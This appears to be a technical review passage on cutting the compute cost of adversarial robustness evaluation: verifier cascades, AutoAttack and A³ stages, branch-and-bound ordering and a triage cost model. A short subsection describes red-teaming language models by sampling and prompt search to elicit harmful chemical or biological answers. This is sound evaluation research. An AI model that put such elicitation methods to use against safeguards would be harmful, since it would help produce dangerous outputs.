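| Network | Budget | Linear verifier certifies | SDP certifies | Cascade certifies | PGD succeeds | Cascade time (min) | Time with PGD first (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN | 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 10% | 190.8 | 158 |
| Grad-NN | 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 16% | 273.7 | 223 |
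| Grad-NN | 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 28% | 254.3 | 172 |
| Grad-NN | 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 58% | 134.1 | 44 |
| LP-NN | 0.10 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 12% | 59.2 | 20 |
| LP-NN | 0.15 | 80% | 84% | 84% | 12% | 63.7 | 25 |
| LP-NN | 0.20 | 78% | 66% | 82% | 16% | 65.1 | 18 |
| LP-NN | 0.25 | 78% | 22% | 78% | 22% | 34.3 | 0 |

At a budget of 0.10, the SDP verifier alone takes 328.98 minutes per image. The cascade certifies the same 88% of images in 42% less time on Grad-NN and 82% less on LP-NN. Two refinements described below raise the reported saving to as much as 89.5%.

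The fast verifier certifies almost twice as many images on the network trained with its own relaxation, so an evaluator who knows how a network was trained can use that to choose which verifier to run first. At larger budgets, the cascade can also certify more images than the SDP verifier alone, even though the SDP relaxation is supposed to be tighter. Maleki and Adibi explain that this happens because the SDP solver often fails to converge. On Grad-NN at 0.25, the cascade certifies 36% of images, which is exactly the sum of the two verifiers' separate rates, 14% and 22%, so the SDP verifier must have failed on every image that the linear one certified.

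### What an attack would add

CRV's cascade includes no attack, so every vulnerable image goes through the slowest verifier. Maleki and Adibi use PGD only to count vulnerable images. Their algorithm also labels every image without a certificate "non-robust", although some are unresolved.

Their figures can be used to estimate how much time an attack would save. On Grad-NN at 0.10, the linear verifier certifies 42% of images and leaves 58% for the SDP verifier. The reported time of 190.8 minutes appears to be 58% of the SDP verifier's 328.98 minutes, with the linear verifier's time counted as zero. PGD breaks another 10% of images, and removing them would leave 48% for the SDP verifier and reduce the average to about 158 minutes. On LP-NN, the share left for the SDP verifier would fall from 18% to 6%, and the time from 59 minutes to about 20. These estimates also count PGD's time as zero,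 which is reasonable when an SDP check takes hours.

In the extreme case, LP-NN at 0.25, the linear verifier certifies 78% of images and PGD breaks the other 22%, so these two quick checks settle every image. The cascade takes 34 minutes per image, and all of that time goes to images that PGD can break.

These calculations assume that the SDP verifier takes the same time on every image, but it checks the rival classes one at a time and stops when it fails to rule one out. It needs all nine checks to certify an image, but may need only one when it cannot certify it. This probably explains why its average time falls to 156 minutes at 0.25, where it certifies only 22% of images. The linear verifier may therefore save more time than calculated, because the images it certifies would mostly have needed all nine checks. The attack may save less, because the images it succeeds on cannot be certified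 and may have needed fewer checks.

The assumption that every image takes the same time to verify is even less realistic for branch-and-bound. Images that neither an attack nor a quick bound can settle are likely to need more splits than average, so removing half of the images may save much less than half of the time.

### A quick stage can cost more than it saves

Maleki and Adibi also apply the cascade idea within the SDP verifier. Their Stepwise Relaxation starts with few constraints and adds more only if the image is still uncertified. On Grad-NN at 0.10, the version with the fewest constraints certifies 42% of images and takes 104 minutes per image. An intermediate version certifies 88% in 152 minutes, and the full version certifies the same 88% in 329 minutes. Running the versions in sequence takes 231 minutes. A faster variant, which appears to drop the full version, takes 192 minutes.

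Both sequences are slower than running the intermediate version on every image. The first stage takes 104 minutes per image and lets 42% of images skip a 152-minute check, which saves only 64 minutes per image on average. An extra stage saves time only if its running time per input is less than the share of inputs it settles multiplied by the time each of those inputs would otherwise take. The linear verifier easily meets this condition because it takes almost no time. At the three larger budgets, the loosest SDP version certified no images, and the intermediate version alone was again faster than either sequence.

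The full cascade with these refinements reportedly saves up to 87.3% of the running time in its stepwise version and 89.5% in its faster one, but these figures need some caution. Both running times equal the share of images that the linear verifier fails to certify, multiplied by the refined SDP verifier's average time over all images. But the remaining images are not typical. On LP-NN, two thirds of them never receive a certificate, compared with 12% of all images, so a larger share go through every stage.

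### Where the text and tables disagree

Several figures in the paper conflict. The linear verifier certifies 88% of images on LP-NN at 0.10 according to the text, but 82% according to the table, which fits the reported time of 59.2 minutes. Stepwise Relaxation is also described in the text as up to 32% faster. This figure seems to come from the row for 0.25, where it was 32% slower, taking 206 minutes against 156 for the full verifier. Its largest time saving was 31%, at 0.15.

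The 48% ceiling on robust accuracy mentioned in the first section comes from the paper's introduction, which describes an experiment where the SDP verifier certified only 22% of images and the cascade 36%. These figures match the results for Grad-NN at 0.25, but PGD broke 58% of images there, so at most 42% can be robust, not 48%. The introduction also gives the combined running time as 72 minutes, which is the time for the fastest variant, while the plain cascade took 134 minutes.

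A larger doubt is that the SDP results are identical for both networks at all four budgets, down to the hundredth of a minute. That would be very unlikely for two networks trained differently, so the savings on LP-NN are less certain. The certified shares are all even percentages, as they would be for a sample of 50 images, so a difference of two percentage points may represent a single image.

A five-hour check is also an easy baseline to beat. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) ran the complete verifier MIPVerify on a convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 ReLU units, also at a budget of 0.1. It reached a verdict on every correctly classified image, taking about 19 minutes per image. The networks and hardware differ, but an evaluator should not assume that an incomplete verifier is always faster than a complete one.

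### Stopping hopeless runs

Even after the quick checks, a complete verifier can spend most of its time on problems it never solves. α,β-CROWN solved 979 of 980 problems for a small convolutional network in 1.3 hours of GPU time, but on another benchmark it used 51.7 hours and solved only 193 of 500. Kaulen, König and Hoos aimed to recognise runs that will time out and stop them early.

The method pauses the verifier at regular intervals, and a classifier predicts whether the run will exceed the time limit. If the classifier's confidence in a timeout exceeds a threshold θ, the method stops the run and reports the result as unknown. Setting θ = 0.5 stops doubtful runs quickly, while raising it to 0.99 limits early stopping to runs the classifier rates as almost certain to time out.

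The classifier uses some measurements taken before branch-and-bound begins. One is the logit margin, also called the prediction margin, which is used as a proxy for closeness to the decision boundary. Others are the initial bounds, the number of ReLU units whose input can be either positive or negative, and how close the initial attack came to changing the class. During the run, the classifier also uses the current bounds, the number of subproblems, and the share of them already verified.

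On average, the method cut total running time by 64% while solving a comparable number of problems. It can stop a run that would have succeeded, losing a certificate or counterexample, but it never creates a false one. The main overhead is training, because the developers first had to run a set of training problems to the full time limit for each verifier and benchmark. The method therefore suits large evaluations better than small ones.

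This is one of the closest existing uses of the logit margin in a verification pipeline. But the margin is only one of many features, and the method determines when to stop a run already in progress, so the 64% saving doesn't show how well the margin alone would rank inputs before verification.

### Verifying a sample instead of every input

An evaluator who wants to describe a network as a whole may not need to verify every test image. Bosman and colleagues used complete verifiers to estimate the input margin of many images and studied the resulting robustness distribution. On MNIST networks, the distributions looked roughly log-normal, meaning the logarithms of the margins approximately followed a bell curve.

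*Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Kielhöfer, 2024) tested whether assuming this shape could reduce the number of images to verify when estimating the margin that 95% of images exceed. Without that assumption, the sorted margins give a 95% confidence interval for the estimate. With 1,000 images, the interval runs from about the 37th smallest margin to the 64th.

Assuming a log-normal distribution reduced the number of images used to about 30. Kielhöfer repeated this estimate 100 times on each of three MNIST networks, using different images each time. The results agreed with the estimate from about 1,000 images around 80% of the time, but some were far off. Kielhöfer concludes that the log-normal assumption is too strong for reliable use.

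An estimate from a sample of 30 depends heavily on that assumption. There is a 21% chance that none of the 30 images has a margin in the lowest 5%, and then the estimate for that region comes entirely from the assumed curve. Without the assumption, even a one-sided lower limit on the 5th percentile requires at least 59 images at 95% confidence.

The images must also form a random sample, as for any estimate of robust accuracy from part of a test set.

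### Ordering the work within one input

Branch-and-bound raises a similar question of order within a single verification problem. Each split creates two subproblems, and a simple implementation handles them in the order they appear. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, instead start with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample.

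Their method, Oliva, uses the lower bound p̂ from an incomplete verifier. A positive p̂ closes the subproblem, while a negative one means that the relaxation allows a violation. If the point the verifier returns is not a real counterexample, Oliva gives the subproblem the score

λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p̂ / p̂_min,

where depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLU units in the network, p̂_min is the lowest bound, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A more negative bound raises the score. So does a greater depth, because each split makes the relaxation tighter and a violation that remains is more likely to be real.

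In the Oliva paper's worked example, the first split leaves two subproblems with bounds of −2 and −1.8. Oliva expands the one with −2 first and finds a real counterexample inside it. The standard order finds a counterexample after two more calls to the incomplete verifier. Another version of Oliva sometimes randomly chooses a subproblem that seems less likely to contain a counterexample, and does so less often as the search continues. This can help when the score is misleading.

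Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 problems from five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The largest speed-up was about 80-fold, but the median was just over twofold. The gain came mainly from problems with counterexamples, while robust inputs took about as long as before. This makes sense because one counterexample ends the search, but a certificate requires the verifier to close every subproblem. A bad order can therefore delay the answer without making it wrong.

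On 173 problems for one CIFAR-10 network, the version of Oliva that always picks the highest score solved 154, while α,β-CROWN solved 58. The comparison may favor Oliva, because α,β-CROWN uses a graphics processor to process many subproblems at once, and Zhang and colleagues describe an eight-core server without mentioning one. They also chose budgets at which the standard method had to split the problem, so the average speed-up on an ordinary test set would probably be smaller.

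*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) orders subproblems in a related way, using Monte Carlo tree search to balance promising subproblems against less explored ones. Its evaluation covers 552 problems.

### Verifying similar inputs together

Most verifiers verify each image separately, even when a network processes several images in nearly the same way. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen designed BaVerLy to share some of this work across images. It groups images of the same class that switch on similar sets of ReLU units, analyses each image separately up to a chosen layer, and then verifies the rest of the network for the whole group at once.

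If the joint check succeeds, every image in the group is robust. If it fails, BaVerLy identifies one suspect image, verifies it separately, and continues with the others. The suspect may still be robust, because the joint check covers some combinations of values that no image in the group can produce. BaVerLy also learns from earlier groups how large the next one should be.

The main experiment used 20 sets of 100 images on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one with MIPVerify. The largest speed-up was 4.1-fold, which cut the time from 23.6 hours to 5.8. Both methods are complete and gave the same answers.

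Vulnerable images reduce the speed-up because BaVerLy has to remove them from their groups. The speed-up was between 1.4 and 1.7 in the five sets where fewer than 90% of correctly classified images were robust, and between 1.5 and 4.1 in the other 15 sets.

For one class of digits on several MNIST networks, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared the images that BaVerLy verified in groups with those it had to check separately. The images checked separately had smaller logit margins, and at least half of them were vulnerable. An evaluator could attack images with small margins first and leave them out of the groups. BaVerLy forms groups by ReLU activity, so this use of logit margins remains untested.

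One of the smaller experiments comparing BaVerLy with MIPVerify suggests how much time quick checks might save. Of 88 correctly classified MNIST images at a budget of 0.1, 69 were robust and 19 were vulnerable. MIPVerify took 27.9 hours to determine this, and BaVerLy took 19.3. An incomplete verifier called DeepZ could certify 56 of the robust images. If DeepZ ran first and an attack found all 19 vulnerable images, only 13 images would need a complete verifier. Those 13 would take about four hours at MIPVerify's average time per image, although they would probably be slower than average.

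## Which inputs deserve a stronger attack?

When a network is too large for a verifier, an evaluator can only use attacks, and strong attacks are slow. The standard tools therefore attack every input briefly, then keep attacking the ones that survive. The tools differ in which survivors they attack further.

### AutoAttack's four stages

AutoAttack, the reference in earlier sections, runs four attacks in a fixed order. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because badly tuned attacks had made many published defences seem more robust than they were.

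The first attack, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far.

APGD-CE tries to raise the cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of this loss can round to exactly zero, and the attack stops making progress. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, accuracy was still 79.7% under APGD-CE alone. Under the second attack, APGD-T, it fell to 41.2%. APGD-T aims at the nine strongest rival classes in turn and uses a variant of the difference of logits ratio,

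DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For a correctly classified input, the bracket on top is the logit margin. Logits of 10, 8 and 6 give −2/4 = −0.5, and so do logits of 100, 80 and 60, so rescaling the network doesn't affect this loss.

The third attack is FAB-T, a version of FAB that also targets nine rival classes. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help the attack, and runs the network up to 5,000 times.

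Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as vulnerable if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using several attacks matters because they break different images. On one network, accuracy was 33.6% under APGD-T alone and 31.2% under FAB-T alone, but 29.4% under all four together.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, all from published defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and don't regard it as the ultimate attack.

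### What the later stages add

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each stage of AutoAttack contributes. The team ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for each of four networks and counted queries (forward and backward passes). The table shows two of the networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The second relies on masked gradients. "Unbroken" is the share of images for which no attack has yet succeeded.

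| Attacks run so far | Wide ResNet: unbroken | Wide ResNet: queries per image | Masked network: unbroken | Masked network: queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 71.4% | 196 | 34.4% | 142 |
| and APGD-T | 67.8% | 1,440 | 23.3% | 610 |
| and FAB-T | 67.8% | 3,290 | 23.3% | 1,210 |
| and Square | 67.8% | 6,683 | 13.7% | 1,766 |

On the wide ResNet, the last two attacks used more than three quarters of the queries and broke nothing new. The results were almost the same on the other two networks without masking. On the masked network, Square broke 96 of the 233 images that had survived every other attack.

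Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks aren't worth their compute on standard robust networks. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a network masks its gradients can find out with little compute by running Square on a random sample of survivors. If it breaks none of 100, it would probably break fewer than about 3% of the rest. On the masked network, it would have broken about 40 of 100.

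AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, so it takes longest on the most robust networks. Scionis and colleagues ran it on 13 networks under the ℓ∞ norm, and its average ranged from 192 queries per image on a network with no robust images to 6,691 on one where 67.8% of images withstood it. Nearly all of the computing time on a robust network therefore goes to images that AutoAttack never breaks.

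### How researchers use AutoAttack now

AutoAttack remains the usual choice, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's current standard tool. Researchers often run it on only part of a test set. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024 validation images for each network. At a robust accuracy of 50%, a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

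Criticism has shifted from individual attacks to the whole evaluation procedure. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness evaluations are particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES can mask gradients with certain training settings. It also cites defences that use an image generator to clean up perturbed images, which looked stronger than they were because evaluators ran the random clean-up step only once or computed its gradients wrongly.

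Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack tests a single perturbation budget, has no fixed-compute version for people with less computing time, and doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. They also found that network rankings depend heavily on the perturbation budget. When they varied it under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places.

### Dropping the images that look hardest

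AutoAttack gives every survivor the same treatment, however far it is from breaking. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, give up on the images that look hardest and spend the time on the others. Their attack, A³, runs PGD repeatedly from new starting points. Before each restart, it sorts the images by the loss

max_{c≠y} f_c(x′) − f_y(x′),

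where x′ is the perturbed image and y is the correct class. This is the logit margin with its sign reversed, measured after an attack instead of on the original image. It is negative while the image holds out and reaches zero when a rival class catches up. A³ drops the images with the lowest loss, using the schedule

share dropped at restart r = φ + r·ι

iterations at restart r = γ + r·ν.

In the main experiments, φ = 0, ι = 0.1, γ = 25 and ν = 5. The first run (r = 0) attacks every image for 25 iterations. At r = 3, the attack drops 30% of the images and gives the others 40 iterations. The number of iterations stops growing at 50. The share of images dropped rises to 90%, then in smaller steps to 97%.

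For 1,000 images that never break, following the schedule until the share of images dropped reaches 97% takes twelve runs and about 215,000 iterations in total. Giving every image the full number of iterations in each run would take 525,000.

The schedule reflects an experiment on five defended networks. Liu and colleagues attacked every image for up to 2,000 iterations, then checked how the images that eventually broke had ranked by loss at earlier iterations. These images were in the top 60% after 100 iterations and in the top 5% or higher later on. An early ranking can therefore rule out only the images with the lowest loss. Accordingly, A³ runs 130 iterations on an image before it keeps only the top 60%.

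A³ also adapts its starting points. Before each PGD run, it pushes the logits in a chosen direction for a few steps. The first run uses random directions, and later runs favour the kind of direction that led to successful attacks on the same network.

### How much of the gain comes from dropping images?

On nearly 50 networks, A³ used on average 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. It also broke more images on every network, so measured robust accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points lower on average.

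A³ makes fewer forward passes than AutoAttack partly because it leaves out Square. On a TRADES network, AutoAttack made 42.0 million forward passes over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Running Square on the 5,308 images that survived must have taken about 26.5 million of these. Without those passes, the saving on this network would be about fourfold instead of nearly twelvefold. A³ is still much faster, but someone worried about masked gradients would have to add Square back.

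The saving was also smaller on several networks where ordinary PGD greatly overestimates robustness. On three of them, AutoAttack needed only about 2.7 times as many forward passes and 1.5 times as many backward passes as A³.

Liu and colleagues also tested the two ideas separately by adding them to four existing attacks, with 500 iterations per image. Both helped, but improving the attack mattered more than choosing the images better. Once the better starting directions were in place, dropping images lowered the measured accuracy by a further 0.04 to 0.40 points on three conventional robust networks and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on a fourth, where PGD does badly. For PGD, the starting directions had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points on the first three networks and by 14.9 on the fourth.

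### Near misses or comfortable survivors?

A³ keeps attacking the images it came closest to breaking, while another policy would send the most robust-looking images to a stronger check. Suppose a quick attack leaves 700 images unbroken. A strong attack takes one minute per image and would break 20 of the 100 nearest misses, but only 3 of the other 600. In 100 minutes, attacking the nearest misses would find 20 adversarial examples, while attacking 100 of the others at random would have at most a 50% chance of finding any.

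Near misses are therefore the right choice for someone who wants the tightest upper limit on robust accuracy or as many failures as possible to study. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* supports this choice. It used an exact solver to show that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the image's input margin was close to the perturbation budget.

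If an evaluator needs to rely on individual images being robust, the images that survived PGD by a wide margin need another check. Otherwise the three vulnerable images among the 600 would pass as robust, since more work on the near misses would never reveal them. The check should use a different method, such as Square or a verifier, because PGD may have failed on these images due to useless gradients. In that case a longer PGD run could fail in the same way, while a different method might still work.

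A³'s result remains valid when it drops images, because they count as unbroken and the measured robust accuracy is still an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. But a dropped image may have received only 25 iterations, so it shouldn't be treated as one that a thorough attack failed to break.

Liu and colleagues sort images by the gap that remains after an attack, so their results don't show how well the logit margin of the original image would work for sorting them. The gap after an attack should be the better guide, because it partly reflects how quickly the logits change near each image, but measuring it requires at least one short attack.

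### Paying for attacks in stages

Scionis and colleagues let the evaluator choose how much effort to put into the evaluation. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, rather than any perturbation within a fixed size limit. For each image, they keep the smallest distance that any attack found. Plotting the share of images with a distance above ε against ε shows how a network's accuracy falls as the perturbation limit ε grows.

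Their evaluation has three tiers of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. To build the tiers, they ran every attack on 17 networks and recorded its progress. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly added the queries that, per query, moved the result most toward that of the full pool of attacks. Under ℓ∞, the 4,000-query tier gives 800 queries to an attack called FMN and the other 3,200 to minimum-norm versions of APGD. Each tier contains the one below it, so an evaluator can stop after 4,000 queries and resume the same run later.

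More queries can lower the curve but not raise it, because an input's recorded distance is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. That distance is an upper bound on the input's margin. An image with a recorded distance of 9/255 after 4,000 queries might have one of 7/255 after 12,000, but not one of 10/255.

This lets an evaluator decide early between two networks. In the paper's example, the evaluator has already tested an established network with 12,000 queries per image and wants to know whether a new one improves on it. If the new network's curve is already below the old one's after 4,000 queries, the evaluator rejects it after using a third of the budget, because further queries can only lower the curve. If the curves are close, the run continues.

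The decision is final only relative to the old network's measured curve. That curve is also an upper limit, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new network's curve. The early result therefore shows that the new network cannot beat the old one's score in this test. To prove that the new network is less robust at some budget, the evaluator would need to certify the old network's robustness on enough images.

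The 12,000-query version was at least as strong as AutoAttack under ℓ2 at the usual budget on all 13 networks that weren't used to build the tiers. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger on eight of them, and the average difference was 0.2 percentage points in its favour. Scionis and colleagues warn that the method doesn't faithfully evaluate networks that mask gradients, because every attack in its pool uses them.

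### From networks to single images

The tiers rank networks and treat all images alike, but the same reasoning applies to individual images. Once an attack finds an adversarial example within the budget, more queries cannot change that result, so an evaluator interested in only one budget can stop. Images whose closest adversarial example so far is just outside the budget are good candidates for the next tier, while those whose closest example is at three times the budget are poor ones, unless there is reason to suspect masked gradients.

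The published results suggest that reserving the stronger attack for selected inputs could save many queries. Between the 4,000- and 12,000-query tiers, robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget didn't change on seven of the 13 networks and fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on the others. With 1,000 images per network, the extra 104 million queries broke only 14 more images out of 13,000. Most of those queries were unnecessary at that budget, although they also improved the rest of the curve.

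If the 14 images had distances only slightly above the budget after the first tier, an evaluator could have found them by continuing with a few hundred images. The paper doesn't report those distances, but Scionis and colleagues recorded the best distance every ten queries, so they could get them from their data without running new attacks.

### Fewer images and shorter attacks

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) reduced the computation needed for attacks without choosing images by difficulty. The paper tests a new final layer for robust classifiers, using a single graphics card. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang attacked a random 25% of the test images. Wang also cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB. Together, the smaller sample and shorter attacks reduce the number of gradient steps to about a tenth.

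Wang estimates that the measured accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard, and attributes the difference to borderline images that more attack steps would have broken. This fits the pattern in A³, where the images that break late are ones the attack had nearly broken earlier.

The random sample could also explain some of the difference. With 2,500 of 10,000 images and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points. Wang used the same sample for every network, so if it happened to contain slightly more robust images than the full test set, every network would look better. Running 100 steps on the same 2,500 images would separate the two effects.

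Wang argues that the discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons, because all networks faced the same settings. That is reasonable for the choice of images but less certain for the number of steps, since two networks can need different numbers of steps before an attack succeeds on their borderline images. Wang acknowledges that the new layer obscures gradients, and to compensate also attacked substitute networks with more useful gradients and ran the Square attack. On CIFAR-100, the smallest improvement from the new layer was 0.4 points, so a small difference in how the two versions respond to shorter attacks could matter.

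A staged version of the same shortcut would run 40 steps on every image in the sample, then continue to 100 steps only on the correctly classified images that are closest to being misclassified. If Wang's explanation is right, this would recover most of the missing 0.5 points with a fraction of the compute.

### Attacks that borrow from verifiers

Some images survive PGD because the gradient never points towards the adversarial example. In the toy network from the first section, for example, the gradient at (−1, 0) is zero, so PGD doesn't move from there. Yet a budget of 1.2 is enough to reach (0.2, 1.2), where class B's logit is 1.4, higher than class A's. Random starting points help only partly, because the gradient is also zero in two thirds of the box.

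Branch-and-bound doesn't depend on that gradient. It considers the case where the first hidden unit is on, which requires x₁ + x₂ to be positive. In that case, the logit of B is at least x₁ + x₂, and increasing both inputs leads directly to (0.2, 1.2).

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in an attack that targets the hard cases where existing attacks fail. The attack searches combinations of active and inactive ReLU units instead of pixel values. Earlier attacks of this kind relied on general mixed-integer solvers, which limited them to small networks and easy problems. The new attack guides its search with bounds computed on a graphics processor. In experiments, it found adversarial examples where pixel-based attacks had failed, and it was faster and more successful than the solver-based attacks.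 Zhang, Wang and colleagues have since added it to the verifier α,β-CROWN.

A verifier that splits a problem into parts can also run an attack on each part. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) describes such a procedure for networks that compute polynomials. It cuts the input box in half along its widest side, rather than splitting on hidden units, and runs PGD in each half, so the search ends as soon as PGD finds an adversarial example.

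*FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness under the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels. When its main method cannot decide, it falls back on a mixed-integer solver that can return an adversarial example. For some images, it proves that no change to ε pixels alters the class and also finds a change to ε + 1 pixels that does. Together, these two results show that the image's input margin is exactly ε + 1.

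If a network is small enough for a verifier to handle, an evaluator can send the images that quicker checks leave unresolved to a tool such as α,β-CROWN, which tries a stronger attack and may also certify some images as robust in the same run.

### Language models

No verifier can prove that a full-scale language model will never produce a harmful answer, so evaluators must rely on sampling and search. Sampling means running the same prompt many times, because a model that usually refuses may occasionally comply. Search means changing the prompt to find a version more likely to get a harmful answer.

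*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) scores each prompt by its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This score distinguishes between prompts that look equally safe after one answer each. Estimating a small probability by sampling takes many answers. The model can instead compute the probability of one specific harmful answer in a single forward pass, but this misses other harmful answers.

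Their method predicts how large p will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set. It converts each probability to

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fits a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of prompts with a higher score, using the ten highest-scoring prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1%. Extending the line gives about 4.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

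Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts rely on later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. That isn't the case when an attacker keeps refining a prompt, because refined prompts differ from the test prompts much as adversarial perturbations differ from random noise.

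The forecast describes a set of prompts and cannot identify which untested prompt will be the worst. But the probabilities for individual prompts could serve as robustness scores, and the prompts with the highest probabilities could get a longer search. Jones and colleagues use their forecasts for a related choice, how to divide computing time between models that generate test prompts. A direct test of triage would instead divide the time between individual prompts by score, then check whether this finds more failures than an equal split.

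## How much computation does triage save, and how many vulnerable inputs does it miss?

If an evaluator skips the slow check on every input that the score doesn't flag, the saving depends on the score's error rates, the share of vulnerable inputs, and how long the slow check takes on the flagged inputs.

### A cost model

Let N be the number of inputs, s the cost of scoring one, and c the average cost of a full check, such as a strong attack followed by a verifier. The evaluator fully checks a random calibration sample of m inputs to set the cut-off, then fully checks every other input that the score flags. If the score flags a share f of the inputs, the two costs are

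with triage: N·s + m·c + f·(N − m)·c

without triage: N·c

Triage is therefore cheaper when

s/c < (1 − m/N)·(1 − f).

The flagged share depends on the vulnerable share v, the share t of vulnerable inputs that the score flags, and the share u of robust inputs that it flags by mistake:

f = v·t + (1 − v)·u.

The logit margin easily meets this break-even condition, but a slow score may not. CLEVER takes about four minutes per image and target class, which is longer than a verifier with a 100-second limit would run.

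Suppose 4,500 of 10,000 inputs are vulnerable, and the score has error rates like those of the best logit margin scores described earlier. It flags 95% of the vulnerable inputs (4,275) and 13% of the robust ones (715), or 4,990 in total. The evaluator checks only the flagged inputs, which saves about half the checks but leaves 5,010 inputs unresolved. Of those, 225 (4.5%) are vulnerable. Checking 4,990 inputs at random would take the same amount of computation but leave about 2,250 vulnerable inputs unchecked.

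Checking a calibration sample of 500 inputs lowers the saving from 50% to 48%, because about 250 of them would otherwise have needed no check. A poor score eliminates most of the saving. If the score flags 83% of robust inputs, as on the two networks where the logit margin fails, the evaluator has to check 8,840 inputs and still misses 225 vulnerable inputs.

The full check here includes the quick attack and quick bound that current verifiers already run first.

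### When few or most inputs are vulnerable

With the same error rates, the share of checks saved before calibration is 0.87 − 0.82v, so it falls as the vulnerable share rises.

| Vulnerable share | Flagged | Missed | Checks saved | Vulnerable share of unflagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,464 | 10 | 85% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2,940 | 100 | 71% | 1.4% |
| 45% | 4,990 | 225 | 50% | 4.5% |
| 70% | 7,040 | 350 | 30% | 12% |
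| 95% | 9,090 | 475 | 9% | 52% |

Triage works best when most inputs are robust. When 95% of inputs are vulnerable, it saves only 9% of the checks, and more than half of the inputs it skips are vulnerable, so an evaluator would do better to attack every input.

But calibration is harder when few inputs are vulnerable. If the evaluator sets the cut-off at the largest logit margin among k vulnerable inputs in a random sample, the chance of catching a new vulnerable input is k/(k + 1). When 2% of inputs are vulnerable, a sample of 500 contains about 10 vulnerable inputs, which gives an expected detection rate of 91%. Reaching 95% takes 19 vulnerable inputs, or a sample of about 950, and lowers the saving from 85% to about 77%. When 45% are vulnerable, a sample of 500 contains about 225 vulnerable inputs, but a cut-off that catches 95% of them might still catch between 92% and 98% of the vulnerable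 inputs outside the sample, so the number missed could be between about 100 and 350.

### What changes with the perturbation budget

Raising ε makes more inputs vulnerable, sometimes very quickly. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues describe an MNIST network that was robust on all the correctly classified training images they tested at ε = 0.012, but on only 49% at ε = 0.04. With the error rates above, the saving would drop from 87% to 45%.

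The error rates can change too, because a different budget changes which inputs count as robust. In the four-input example from the first section, raising the budget from 8/255 to 12/255 lowers the false positive rate from 50% to zero. In real data the rate could rise or fall, depending on how many robust inputs lie just outside the budget. Ngnawé and colleagues don't report false positive rates at other budgets for the same networks.

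The full check can also become slower when an attacker can change more pixels. With a limit of 30 minutes for most networks, *FocusBranch* verified 99.8% of its candidate problems for three pixels, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five. An evaluator who changes the attacker's budget should therefore measure the error rates and running times again.

### Choosing the cut-off

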